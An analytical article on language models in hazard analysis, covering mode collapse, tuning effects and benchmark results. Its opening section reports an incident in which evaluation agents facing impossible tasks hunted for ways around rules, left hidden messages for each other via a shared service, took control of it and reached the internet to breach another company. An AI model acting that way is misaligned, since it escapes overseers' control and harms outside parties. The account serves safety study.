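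OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an incident in which several conditions combined. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to look for ways around the rules. They shared a software installation service where they could leave messages, and many accepted goals from other agents. Previously unknown weaknesses in that service gave them a way to reach the internet.

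The evaluations lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts around its public products. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

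A stranger condition was that many of the agents misunderstood the scoring. They could already produce the answer the automated scorer required, but had inferred from a public paper that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's technical report on the incident puts more emphasis on a search for solutions. Either way, breaking into another company's systems did not improve the agents' scores. An analyst who had thought of "an agent cheats on the test" would probably have ended the scenario when the agent got the answer.

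Agents could also leave each other messages without anything being broken, by storing notes in the service as files. This supports Khlaaf's complaint about methods that look for faulty components. A HAZOP might have done better, since applying the guide word "as well as" to the service quite directly suggests that messages could pass through it as well as software. That is easy to see in hindsight, but a real team would have had hundreds of other deviations to consider.

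### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Its account shows that most of the individual conditions were familiar.

| Condition | What OpenAI already knew |
|---|---|
| Models find unintended ways to earn a reward | It had published an example about ten years earlier |
| Some tasks might be impossible | None of its models had ever solved 198 of them |
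| An agent might reach the internet | It had designed controls to prevent this |
| Agents might leave messages for one another | An internal team had seen this in late May |
| Some safeguards were off | It had turned them off to measure the models' full abilities |

The published example came from a boat-racing video game, in which an AI player learned to circle round collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had therefore publicly listed this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, as a problem long before 2026. The controls on the test environment also addressed a danger OpenAI had named, unauthorised network activity. But the technical report's description of the risks behind those controls mentions only an agent's connections to the outside and the company's ability to trace them. It omits communication between agents, which 93% of published frameworks also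 leave out.

OpenAI also had more specific warnings. In late June, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July, the service failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have triggered an earlier response.

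So the breach was only partly due to people failing to list what could go wrong. Somebody at OpenAI had already seen agents communicate and reach the internet, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not get that information. As with the controller fault at the Danish distillation unit, a longer list of failure modes would not have helped.

It is also doubtful that such a failure is rare at this scale. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If 20,000 of them had shared the tasks evenly, about 4,400 would have received one that no model had solved. If each of those agents had only a one in 1,000 chance of trying to contact others, the chance that none would try is about 1%. A single message can be enough if other agents find it and reply.

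The conditions were also not independent. Testing the most that a model can do calls for very hard tasks, long working times and fewer safeguards, so the decision to run such a test brought all three together. Multiplying their separate probabilities would have given far too low an estimate of the chance that they would occur together, as with the two pumps that shared a power supply.

OpenAI's first repairs were narrow. In early July, it blocked the weakness that agents had used to take control of the service and rebuilt the service, which also erased their messages. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages and another route to the internet. Wisakanto and colleagues described this behaviour when they wrote that AI systems can discover failure modes nobody knew about. Because of it, a list of known routes goes out of date much faster than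 a list of leaking valves.

Some of the later changes are broader. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken or impossible task and then asking for clarification or stopping. If that training generalises, it could prevent failures unrelated to message boards or Hugging Face.

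## Why language models return common scenarios

A safety team that asks a language model for failures it hasn't thought of may get mostly common ones, even though the model has learned from far more accident reports than any engineer could read. Mode collapse tends to limit each model to a few typical answers, and different models tend to give the same ones. Mode collapse is different from model collapse, which *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes as the loss of variety that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on text from other models.

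### One-word answers from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Nearly every model received each request eight times, in separate conversations. Parikh then counted identical words in 78,348 valid answers, so nobody had to judge whether two answers were similar.

Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and carrot 92% for vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the total, and in the median category the top answer made up 58%. Answers varied more in categories without an obvious example. Honesty was the most common answer for virtues, at only 23%. When asked to "Pick a word", the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time, although they could have chosen any English word.

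Oak was still the first choice in 95% of replies without the one-word limit, so the limit did not cause the concentration. Small or obscure models did not cause it either, since the answers of the 87 models from major AI companies were slightly more concentrated than those of the full set. Users can switch off reasoning, the working that a model writes before it answers, in 25 of the models, and 22 of those gave more conventional answers with it on.

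Models that avoided the top answer mostly agreed on the second. Tesla made up 95% of the inventor answers other than Edison, and mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup. Asking for something unusual had a similar result. In an earlier round with 44 models, "Name a fruit" produced four different fruits and "Name an unusual fruit" produced 12, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the unusual ones. A team that asks for unusual failures may likewise get the most famous ones.

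People's answers vary more than models' do. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with American students surveyed around 2004. The students had listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only each student's first answer. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of the students' answers and 69% of the models'. Only 31% of students listed oak as their first tree. Models also rarely gave some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit listed by 14% of students, but models gave it 3 times in 828.

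The people and the models did different tasks, and the comparison pooled eight answers from each model but took only one from each person. Even when Parikh counted only each model's most frequent answer, the top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the people's in the 14 categories with full data on people. If five people each name a tree, the chance that they all say oak is about 0.3%, compared with about 77% for five models picked at random. Consulting several models may therefore add much less to a list than consulting several people.

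One-word answers are only indirect evidence about hazard lists. Any tree is a correct answer to "Name a tree", but some hazards matter much more than others. A team also asks for many hazards at once and describes a particular system, which could bring up failures that a bare request would not.

### The dispute over longer answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Artificial Hivemind* that models also converge when they write more than one word. In their best-known example, they asked each of 25 models for a metaphor about time 50 times. They said the responses formed just two groups, with time as a river in one and a weaver in the other.

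In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the responses and weavers in 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. In responses from 43 other models that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, the figures were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving. The responses therefore had one dominant comparison and a tail of rare ones, rather than two main groups. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

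Schaeffer and colleagues also questioned how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. Jiang and colleagues used embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can score how alike they are. Their main threshold for convergence was a score of 0.8, and their baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody has compared it with the similarity of people's answers to the same requests.

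If a model's distribution of answers has a tail of rare ones, a safety team might be able to get them by improving the prompt. The team would need a different model if this one could produce only two kinds of answer.

### Frequency in the training text

Some failures appear far more often than others in the text a model learns from. Thousands of manuals discuss stuck valves, but perhaps only one report describes a particular combination of three faults. If one in every 1,000 failures in the text is of a certain kind, and a model reproduces that proportion exactly, then by the rule of three a team would have to ask for a failure about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing that kind. People also don't write about failures in proportion to how often they happen, just as newspapers report some causes of death much more than others.

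But word frequency alone does not explain the census results. Parikh checked how common each answer is in large text collections, and the winning answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but models gave it as a vegetable only 4 times in 828. "Serendipity" ranked 113th among the 122 words that models picked. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the winners would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%. Frequency did have a weaker effect, since more common words tended to get more answers in most categories.

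These counts are a crude test of what a model learns from text, because a model learns which words follow which, and people write "potato" in recipes far more often than in reply to "Name a vegetable". Parikh also tested base models, which are trained on raw text and have had no post-training, by comparing the probabilities they gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the eventual winner first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Raw text therefore seems to give many winners their lead, and post-training widens it.

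### Supervised tuning

Post-training usually begins with supervised tuning, in which developers train the model on example requests and answers. They want to teach it how to answer, but it also learns what to talk about from the examples. If most of the example hazard lists mention power cuts and operator error, the model will learn to mention them too.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, compared base models with their tuned versions. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time", and another model labelled the location, genre and six other features of every story. The stories became more varied with model size among the base models, but less varied with size among the tuned ones. In further training runs, the models that fitted their example answers most closely had the least varied output, and adding more examples reduced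 variety further.

They then tried to change how a model answers without changing what it writes about. They trained models to write a short note on the subject of a text before the text itself, and kept supervised tuning from changing how the models wrote those notes. The loss of variety could be six times smaller with this method than with ordinary tuning. This is good evidence that the narrow range of subjects in the tuning examples causes much of the loss.

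### Preference tuning and typicality bias

Developers then usually collect ratings of the model's answers and tune it to produce answers that would score well. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these ratings favour typical answers, which it calls typicality bias. People find familiar text easier to process and tend to like it more, so a rater may prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers.

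Let *p*₀(*y*) be the probability of answer *y* before preference tuning. If raters reward typicality with weight *a*, the reward for an answer is:

reward(*y*) = quality(*y*) + *a* × ln *p*₀(*y*)

Preference tuning looks for new probabilities *p*(*y*) that give a high average reward. It also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old probabilities, because a model that chases ratings too hard can start writing nonsense that happens to score well. The penalty is *b* times the average of ln(*p*(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) over the tuned model's answers. The best trade-off between reward and penalty has a known solution, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

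*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*) × e^(reward(*y*)/*b*)

Putting the first formula into the second gives:

*p*(*y*) ∝ *p*₀(*y*)^(1 + *a*/*b*) × e^(quality(*y*)/*b*)

For answers of equal quality, the last factor is the same and cancels out. Preference tuning then raises the original probabilities to the power 1 + *a*/*b* and rescales them to add up to 100%. If *a* is positive, the power is greater than 1, so probability shifts from unlikely answers to likely ones.

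Suppose a team asks why a methanol tank might overflow, and the model has four equally good answers. If *a* equals *b*, the power is 2:

| Answer | Before tuning | Squared | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level sensor sticks | 50% | 0.25 | 68% |
| The pump does not stop | 30% | 0.09 | 25% |
| Somebody set the high mark too high | 15% | 0.0225 | 6% |
| The controller uses an old reading after a power cut | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.7% |

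The squares add up to 0.365, and dividing each square by that total gives the last column. If the team asked 100 times before tuning, it would have a 99% chance of seeing the power-cut answer at least once. After tuning, the chance is about 50%.

Raters could prevent this by giving the rare answer a higher quality score. The power-cut answer starts out one tenth as likely as the stuck-sensor answer. To keep that ratio, its quality score would have to be higher than the stuck-sensor answer's by *a* × ln 10, or about 2.3*a*. A safety engineer might well give it the higher score for naming something the team had missed, but someone who rates chatbot answers on every subject probably would not.

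To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness scores from HelpSteer, a public set of ratings. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness scores to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimated weight *a* was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Some of this preference may not be bias, because a typical answer can also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct alternative.

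The measured weight alone does not determine how large the power is in practice, because the power also depends on *b*, which developers choose. Zhang and colleagues also measured typicality as an average per token, whereas their derivation uses the total for the whole answer. If *a* is 0.57 and *b* is 0.1, the derivation gives a power of 6.7, which would cut the probability of the 5% answer to about one in five million. If the weight applies to the average per token instead, the power for answers of 100 tokens is only about 1.06.

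Developers also use language models as judges. Earlier research found that these judges favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. Using a tuned model instead of a base model as the judge may therefore add little to this bias.

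### Models that can describe a distribution but not sample from it

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o varies its answers when the request calls for it. They told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls.

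A higher temperature would not fix this. For some requests, the model's scores for its top two answers differed by more than 14, which makes the first over a million times as likely as the second. Turning that into a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the highest available setting was 2.

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 70% and 30%, figures the request had just stated. Opinion polls were a harder test because the model wasn't given the percentages. The researchers compared its output with the real results on 100 poll questions, using an error measure that runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The error was 0.46 when GPT-4o answered as 100 imaginary people, one at a time, and 0.22 when it estimated the percentages directly.

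A model may therefore have learned that a rare failure is possible but almost never mention it when a team asks for one failure at a time. Verbalized sampling, a prompt from the paper of the same name by Zhang and colleagues, is meant to avoid this by asking for several answers and their probabilities. Jang and colleagues saw the same pattern in five model families besides GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In Parikh's census, the much newer GPT-6 Astra gave answers at least as conventional as GPT-4o's.

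### Which stage of tuning is responsible?

Researchers disagree about whether supervised tuning or preference tuning does more damage. Three of the studies tested models whose developers had released a copy after each stage:

| Model and measure | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, answers that match the census winner (Parikh) | 23% | 54% | 58% |
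| Tülu 3 8B, answers that match the census winner (Parikh) | 5% | 22% | 19% |
| Tülu 3 70B, variety of poems (Zhang and colleagues) | 45.4% | 20.8% | 10.8% |
| OLMo 2, error when sampling (Jang and colleagues) | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

In the census, nearly all of the change came with supervised tuning. That overstates the effect of tuning, because a base model often continues a request instead of answering it, and part of what it learns at this stage is to answer. When Parikh examined the probabilities directly in the larger OLMo model, supervised tuning had not increased the number of categories in which the winner ranked first, but it had raised the winner's average share of the probability among the popular answers from 44% to 58%.

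The poems lost more than half of their variety in supervised tuning and about half of what was left in preference tuning. Typicality bias in ratings can explain only the second loss. In OLMo 2, the two stages reduced variety about equally. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Mingyi Liu, who attributes the loss of variety to preference tuning alone. Liu found that supervised tuning preserved variety, but that after preference tuning, all the answers to a given question meant the same thing for 40–79% of the questions in one test.

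The type of answer may account for some of the disagreement. One-word answers can lose most of their variety in supervised tuning, which leaves little for preference tuning to remove, while poems still vary a lot after supervised tuning. The developer's methods also matter. In Parikh's census, one version of DeepSeek's V3 model gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while another version built from the same base model did so in 7.

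Tuned models can vary too little or too much compared with people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match, and divided it by the same chance for people. A ratio of 2 means that the model has, in effect, half as many answers as people do. On survey questions, three of the four small tuned models they tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of the code, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers. Further training on people's answers brought both high and low ratios closer to 1.

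Tuning does not always make a model's answers less varied, at least in models much smaller than the leading systems. More variety would help a hazard list only if the extra failures could actually happen.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Programs that generate text with a language model often discard the least likely tokens, because one nonsensical word can spoil a whole reply. A common rule, top-*p*, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set total, such as 90%, and drops the rest.

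Suppose each of the four overflow answers is a single token. Before preference tuning, the first three have a combined probability of 95%, so the cutoff removes the power-cut answer. After tuning, the first two have a combined probability of 93%, so the cutoff also removes the wrongly set high mark. A team that kept asking would eventually see both answers if there were no cutoff, but with the cutoff it will never see either.

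In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that no cutoff can solve this problem. They stopped a model partway through a text, tried many possible next tokens and let the model finish each version. Another model then judged whether the result made sense. Sensible and nonsensical tokens were mixed far down the ranking, so a strict cutoff lost many sensible continuations and a loose one let in nonsense. A higher temperature has a similar drawback, because much of the probability it takes from the top answers goes to nonsense. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking sensible tokens first.

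The losses compound over the length of a text. If a cutoff removes 20% of the sensible continuations at each of ten points in a sentence, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the sensible sentences remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove more generally that if a cutoff keeps almost all of the output sensible, the share of sensible texts a model can still produce shrinks exponentially with the number of such points.

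### How each item in a list affects the next

A team usually asks for a list of failures in one request. The model generates each item with the earlier ones already in the text, which discourages repetition, so a list can include answers that separate requests would rarely produce. Some of the models that wrote metaphors about time offered several instead of one, and 26 of the 37 comparisons that Schaeffer and colleagues found appeared only in those lists.

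Longer lists have diminishing returns. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of the correct answers to simple questions language models could list. GPT-4o covered 48% with its first 10 answers, 90% with 50 and 93% with 100. Extending the lists to 1,000 answers raised the figure only to 94%.

The earlier items in a list can also narrow what the model adds later. If a list starts with a stuck sensor, a failed pump and a leaking valve, the most likely fourth item is another broken part, because lists in the training text tend to stick to one kind of thing. A failure in which every part works as designed, as when waves kept switching the Danish pump on and off, is less likely to follow.

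The evidence for this narrowing is indirect. Springer and colleagues asked tuned models for several stories in one reply and told them to make the stories different. These stories varied more than stories from separate requests, but less than the base models' stories. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap came from tuning and how much from the earlier stories in the reply.

Even a model that never repeats itself and is not swayed by earlier items would cover little of a long tail. Suppose it gives each of 10 familiar failures a 9% probability and shares the remaining 10% equally among 1,000 rare ones. A list of 30 would almost certainly contain all 10 familiar failures and 20 of the rare ones, leaving out the other 980.

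## How language models perform as hazard analysts

Researchers have been testing language models on hazard analysis since early 2023. In most of these tests, they gave the model a procedure such as STPA or HAZOP, whose guide words could lead it to list failures that it would miss if simply asked for hazards. The tests give a fair idea of how many of a model's suggestions make sense, but very little of how many hazards it leaves out.

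### A water heater and an aircraft's brakes

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) gave ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, a written description of a water heater. They asked it 78 questions based on STPA's guide words, such as whether switching the heater on too early could heat the water above 90°C. They sorted every word of the answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect.

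Of the 78 answers, 64% contained something useful and 59% contained an error. The answers got worse as the system became more complicated: 11% of the words were incorrect for a heater with one controller and one thermometer, compared with 36% for a version with valves and a second feedback loop. One answer wrongly treated the tank's inlet valve as having no effect on the temperature of the water coming out.

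Each question already described a possible failure, so ChatGPT only had to judge it. Diemert and Weber also told it that there were no other dangerous events, because in earlier runs it had brought up some they hadn't described, such as the water freezing. That instruction made the answers easier to score, but it ruled out the kind of suggestion a team looking for missing hazards would want.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-4o, suggest failures itself. They gave it a list of losses and hazards and a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes, all from the *STPA Handbook*, and asked for 50 unsafe commands and 50 scenarios that could lead to a loss. Annotators judged 78% of the commands and 98% of the scenarios correct and useful. In two earlier trials, including Diemert and Weber's, about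 half or less of the output was correct.

The 98% is less impressive than it looks. The list of hazards included some from the handbook's other examples, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those. The annotators accepted all 22, including one in which a communication error stopped a satellite from collecting scientific data, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. Another scenario, a wing failure that results in "loss of airframe integrity", does little more than restate the hazard. GPT-4o may also have learned from the handbook during training, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge.

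Researchers who had models work alone were less enthusiastic. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second method, FRAM, which examines how ordinary variations in a system's activities can combine. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its answers to earlier prompts, which is a serious weakness in STPA because each step builds on the one before. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which covers trials of ChatGPT on emergency braking and electricity demand, also warns that the model may be too unreliable to use without human intervention, but adds that a carefully designed process could outperform human experts.

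### Worksheets that look right

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models an engineering drawing of a plant's pipes and instruments and had each produce a complete HAZOP worksheet. They compared these worksheets with one experts had prepared. Every model scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19–37% of the scenarios were valid.

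A model's worksheet can closely resemble the experts' and still be wrong. In the methanol tank, a level sensor stuck at a low reading causes an overflow, while one stuck at a high reading stops the pump. A model that wrote "high" instead of "low" as the cause of the overflow would differ from the experts by one word but name the wrong failure.

The models were only slightly better than HAZID, an older, rule-based program that produced correct and useful scenarios about 10–30% of the time, although the two studies may have used different standards. The main advantage of a language model is speed. Liang and Sin (2026) report in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* that their system writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If 19–37% of those rows were valid, an engineer would get 38 to 74 valid rows, but would need almost seven hours to find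 them if checking each row took two minutes.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering. Recurring problems included missed rare hazards and generic or duplicate entries. More than a quarter of the papers were discussions without a full working system.

### Three thousand car hazards

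In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial with nine recent models, including GPT-5.5. They collected 3,000 hazard assessments that certified engineers had written for real vehicle projects. All the assessments concern one malfunction, in which a car's motor drives the wheels when it should not, but the road, weather, speed and traffic vary. The models had to describe what could happen and then rate the risk.

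The models nearly always identified who would be in danger, usually scoring above 0.9 out of 1. They were much worse at describing how the malfunction would lead to an accident, where the best score was 0.200, equivalent to 1.8 on the original 1-to-5 scale. Wu and colleagues conclude that models are better at describing hazards than at rating them, but the easy question of who is in danger raises the average for descriptions.

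The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the engineers described a car going downhill and hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. Wu and colleagues' printed scenario does not mention a hill, so the model may not have been given that detail. But when models leave out details they were given, they reduce many different combinations of conditions to one familiar crash.

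Engineers rate the risk by scoring severity from 0 to 3, exposure (how often the situation arises) from 0 to 4, and controllability from 0 to 3, where 3 means the accident would be difficult or impossible to avoid. A table in ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, converts the three scores into a level. If none of the scores is zero, the level depends only on their total. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. A hazard with a total below 7 needs only ordinary quality management.

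In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers thought a driver could easily avoid a collision, so they gave controllability a 1, for a total of 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or level B. The model gave controllability a 3, which raised the total to 10 and the level to D. That error would cost money but would not make the car less safe.

Other errors were more dangerous. When models answered directly, they rated 14.9% of the cases at levels A to C as needing only ordinary quality management. When Wu and colleagues asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common risk levels equally. A few simple rules based on speed, weather and distance scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

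Every case starts from the same malfunction, so the trial tests whether models can describe and rate a known failure, not whether they would have thought of it.

### Several readings just below their limits

Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models sets of sensor readings and each sensor's safe limit to test whether they notice a joint condition when they have all the information. In 20 scenarios, one reading was above its limit. In another 20, every reading was within its limit, but several were close to it.

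For air pollutants, Iqbal used a formula from workplace safety rules that divides each reading by its limit and adds up the results. A total above 1 signals a possible danger. In one scenario, the pollutants were carbon monoxide, carbon dioxide, fine particles and organic vapours:

56/70 + 1,640/2,000 + 44/55 + 810/1,000 = 0.80 + 0.82 + 0.80 + 0.81 = 3.23

The models correctly compared the readings with their limits in 97.5–100% of the single-sensor tests. In the joint scenarios, they typically listed each reading as safe and concluded that the room was safe.

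The result is plausible, but the numbers behind it are weak. No industrial hygienist has checked the expected answers, though Iqbal recommends this as a next step. The formula is meant for substances that harm the body in similar ways. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen, while fine particles damage the lungs and heart, so adding them may exaggerate the danger. Iqbal also describes his carbon monoxide limit of 70 parts per million as the level the US agency NIOSH considers immediately dangerous to life or health, but that level is 1,200 parts per million.

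The scoring is also questionable. As a check, Iqbal scored whether the models had compared each reading with its own limit. They got 0–29% in the joint scenarios, even though he says they correctly listed the readings as within their limits. The scoring program may have rejected correct answers, although he found no mistakes when he checked 30 answers by hand. DeepSeek's answers to the joint scenarios included 59% of the actions Iqbal wanted, such as ventilating the room, so it must have recommended precautions fairly often. Iqbal also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and newer models might do better.

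### Harmless questions with dangerous consequences

*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models foresee the results of following their own advice. Each of its 455 test cases combines a picture and an innocent question that become dangerous together. In an invented example, someone asks how to keep a bedroom warm overnight and attaches a photo of the room with a charcoal barbecue in it. A good answer would warn that burning charcoal indoors can cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

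Wen and colleagues also tried adding a written safety policy to the request and rewriting the question to be openly malicious. The table shows how often four of the 13 models missed the danger completely.

| Model | Innocent question | With a safety policy | Malicious question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | 52.5% | 31.9% | 0.2% |
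| Gemma 3 12B | 53.6% | 2.9% | 3.7% |

The models could evidently recognise many of these dangers, but often failed to mention them unless something in the request suggested they should. GPT-4o similarly could describe a distribution but not sample from it. More reasoning did not help Gemini 3 Pro, as the version that thinks for longer missed 40.9% of the dangers.

A safety team would probably see a smaller gain from the policies. Each policy was written for one category of danger, so it gave the model a strong hint about where to look. A team searching for an unlisted hazard does not know which hint to give, although it could try the policy for each category in turn.

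The error rates are also higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Wen and colleagues kept cases that leading models had failed. Their abstract gives 67.5% as the worst failure rate for closed models, but their results show that rate for a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The worst closed model, Doubao 1.6, had a failure rate of 61.5%.

### Why agreement with experts does not measure coverage

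Experts also leave out rare hazards, so measuring the completeness of a model's list by comparing it with an expert's can penalise the model for finding hazards the expert missed.

Suppose a system has 20 familiar hazards and 200 rare ones. Experts list 18 of the familiar hazards and 10 of the rare ones. Model A lists the same 18 familiar hazards and nothing else. Model B lists those 18 plus 21 rare hazards, only one of which is on the experts' list.

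| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazards listed | 18 | 39 |
| Hazards that match the experts' list | 18 | 19 |
| Precision (share of the model's list that matches) | 100% | 49% |
| Recall (share of the experts' list that the model found) | 64% | 68% |
| F1 score | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| True coverage of all 220 hazards | 8% | 18% |

The F1 score, a common way to combine precision and recall, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Model B found more than twice as many real hazards as Model A but scored much lower because the comparison counted 20 of its discoveries as mistakes. A developer who used this score to choose or train a model would end up with Model A.

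Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which hazards in the *STPA Handbook* could lead to which losses, and compared its answers with the handbook's. For a radiotherapy machine, GPT-4o found every link the handbook lists, but half of the links it proposed were not listed there. Some of those were valid links that the handbook omits, such as the one between exposing a non-patient to radiation and injury to a patient or non-patient.

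Experts can avoid penalising such discoveries by judging each new item themselves. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) took this kind of approach to radiotherapy planning software. Physicists, engineers and software developers used four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for failure modes that a traditional expert analysis might miss. Counting the additions shows whether a model is useful, but not how many hazards are still missing, because the count leaves out any that neither the model nor the experts thought of. Experts may also reject a real hazard because it sounds far-fetched.

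Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing models on unpublished systems, so that a model cannot have learned the answers in training. That would have helped with the *STPA Handbook* trial. But they also recommend using expert analyses as the reference, which would still omit the hazards the experts missed.

### Checking lists against later incidents

A better test is to have the model list hazards and then check how many later incidents were on the list, because the incidents do not depend on what any expert imagined beforehand. They must happen after the model has finished training, or it might already have read about them. Testers can get results immediately by using an older model. For example, they can compare the list from a model that finished training in 2023 with incidents from 2024 onwards.

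Hospitals have made similar comparisons using lists that people wrote. One compared the two English teams' lists with incident reports, although those incidents had happened before the teams met. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) compared a team's FMEA of lung radiotherapy with two years of local incidents. The final analysis also drew on those incidents, so it was not an independent prediction.

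Kornek, Lotter and colleagues came closer to a true test in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* (2024). They set up terminals where hospital staff could report incidents against 23 failure modes from an earlier FMEA, partly to find out whether such reports could validate that analysis. The language model trials described above relied mainly on experts' answers or opinions. It is unclear whether anyone has checked a model's list against incident reports.

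Even this test could hide poor coverage of the long tail, because most incidents have familiar causes. If 95% of incidents do, a list that covers 90% of those incidents but only 10% of the rest would still match 86% overall (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1). Testers should therefore score the rare incidents separately. A log of 200 incidents would contain about ten rare ones, and the list would match about one. With a sample that small, the true coverage of rare incidents could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so testers would need to combine records from many sites.

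The records have gaps too. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* notes that underreporting often limits incident systems. The test also cannot show that an unmatched item on the list is wrong, because a real failure that happens once in 100 years will probably be missing from a five-year log.

### Engineers and models together

In most proposed designs, the model drafts a list of hazards and an engineer reviews it. The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. People shown a fault tree with branches removed largely overlooked the missing causes. An engineer who starts from a model's list may also overlook what is missing, especially if the list is long and well written. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* raises a related worry, that a model's "illusion of understanding"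 may lead researchers to trust unsafe advice.

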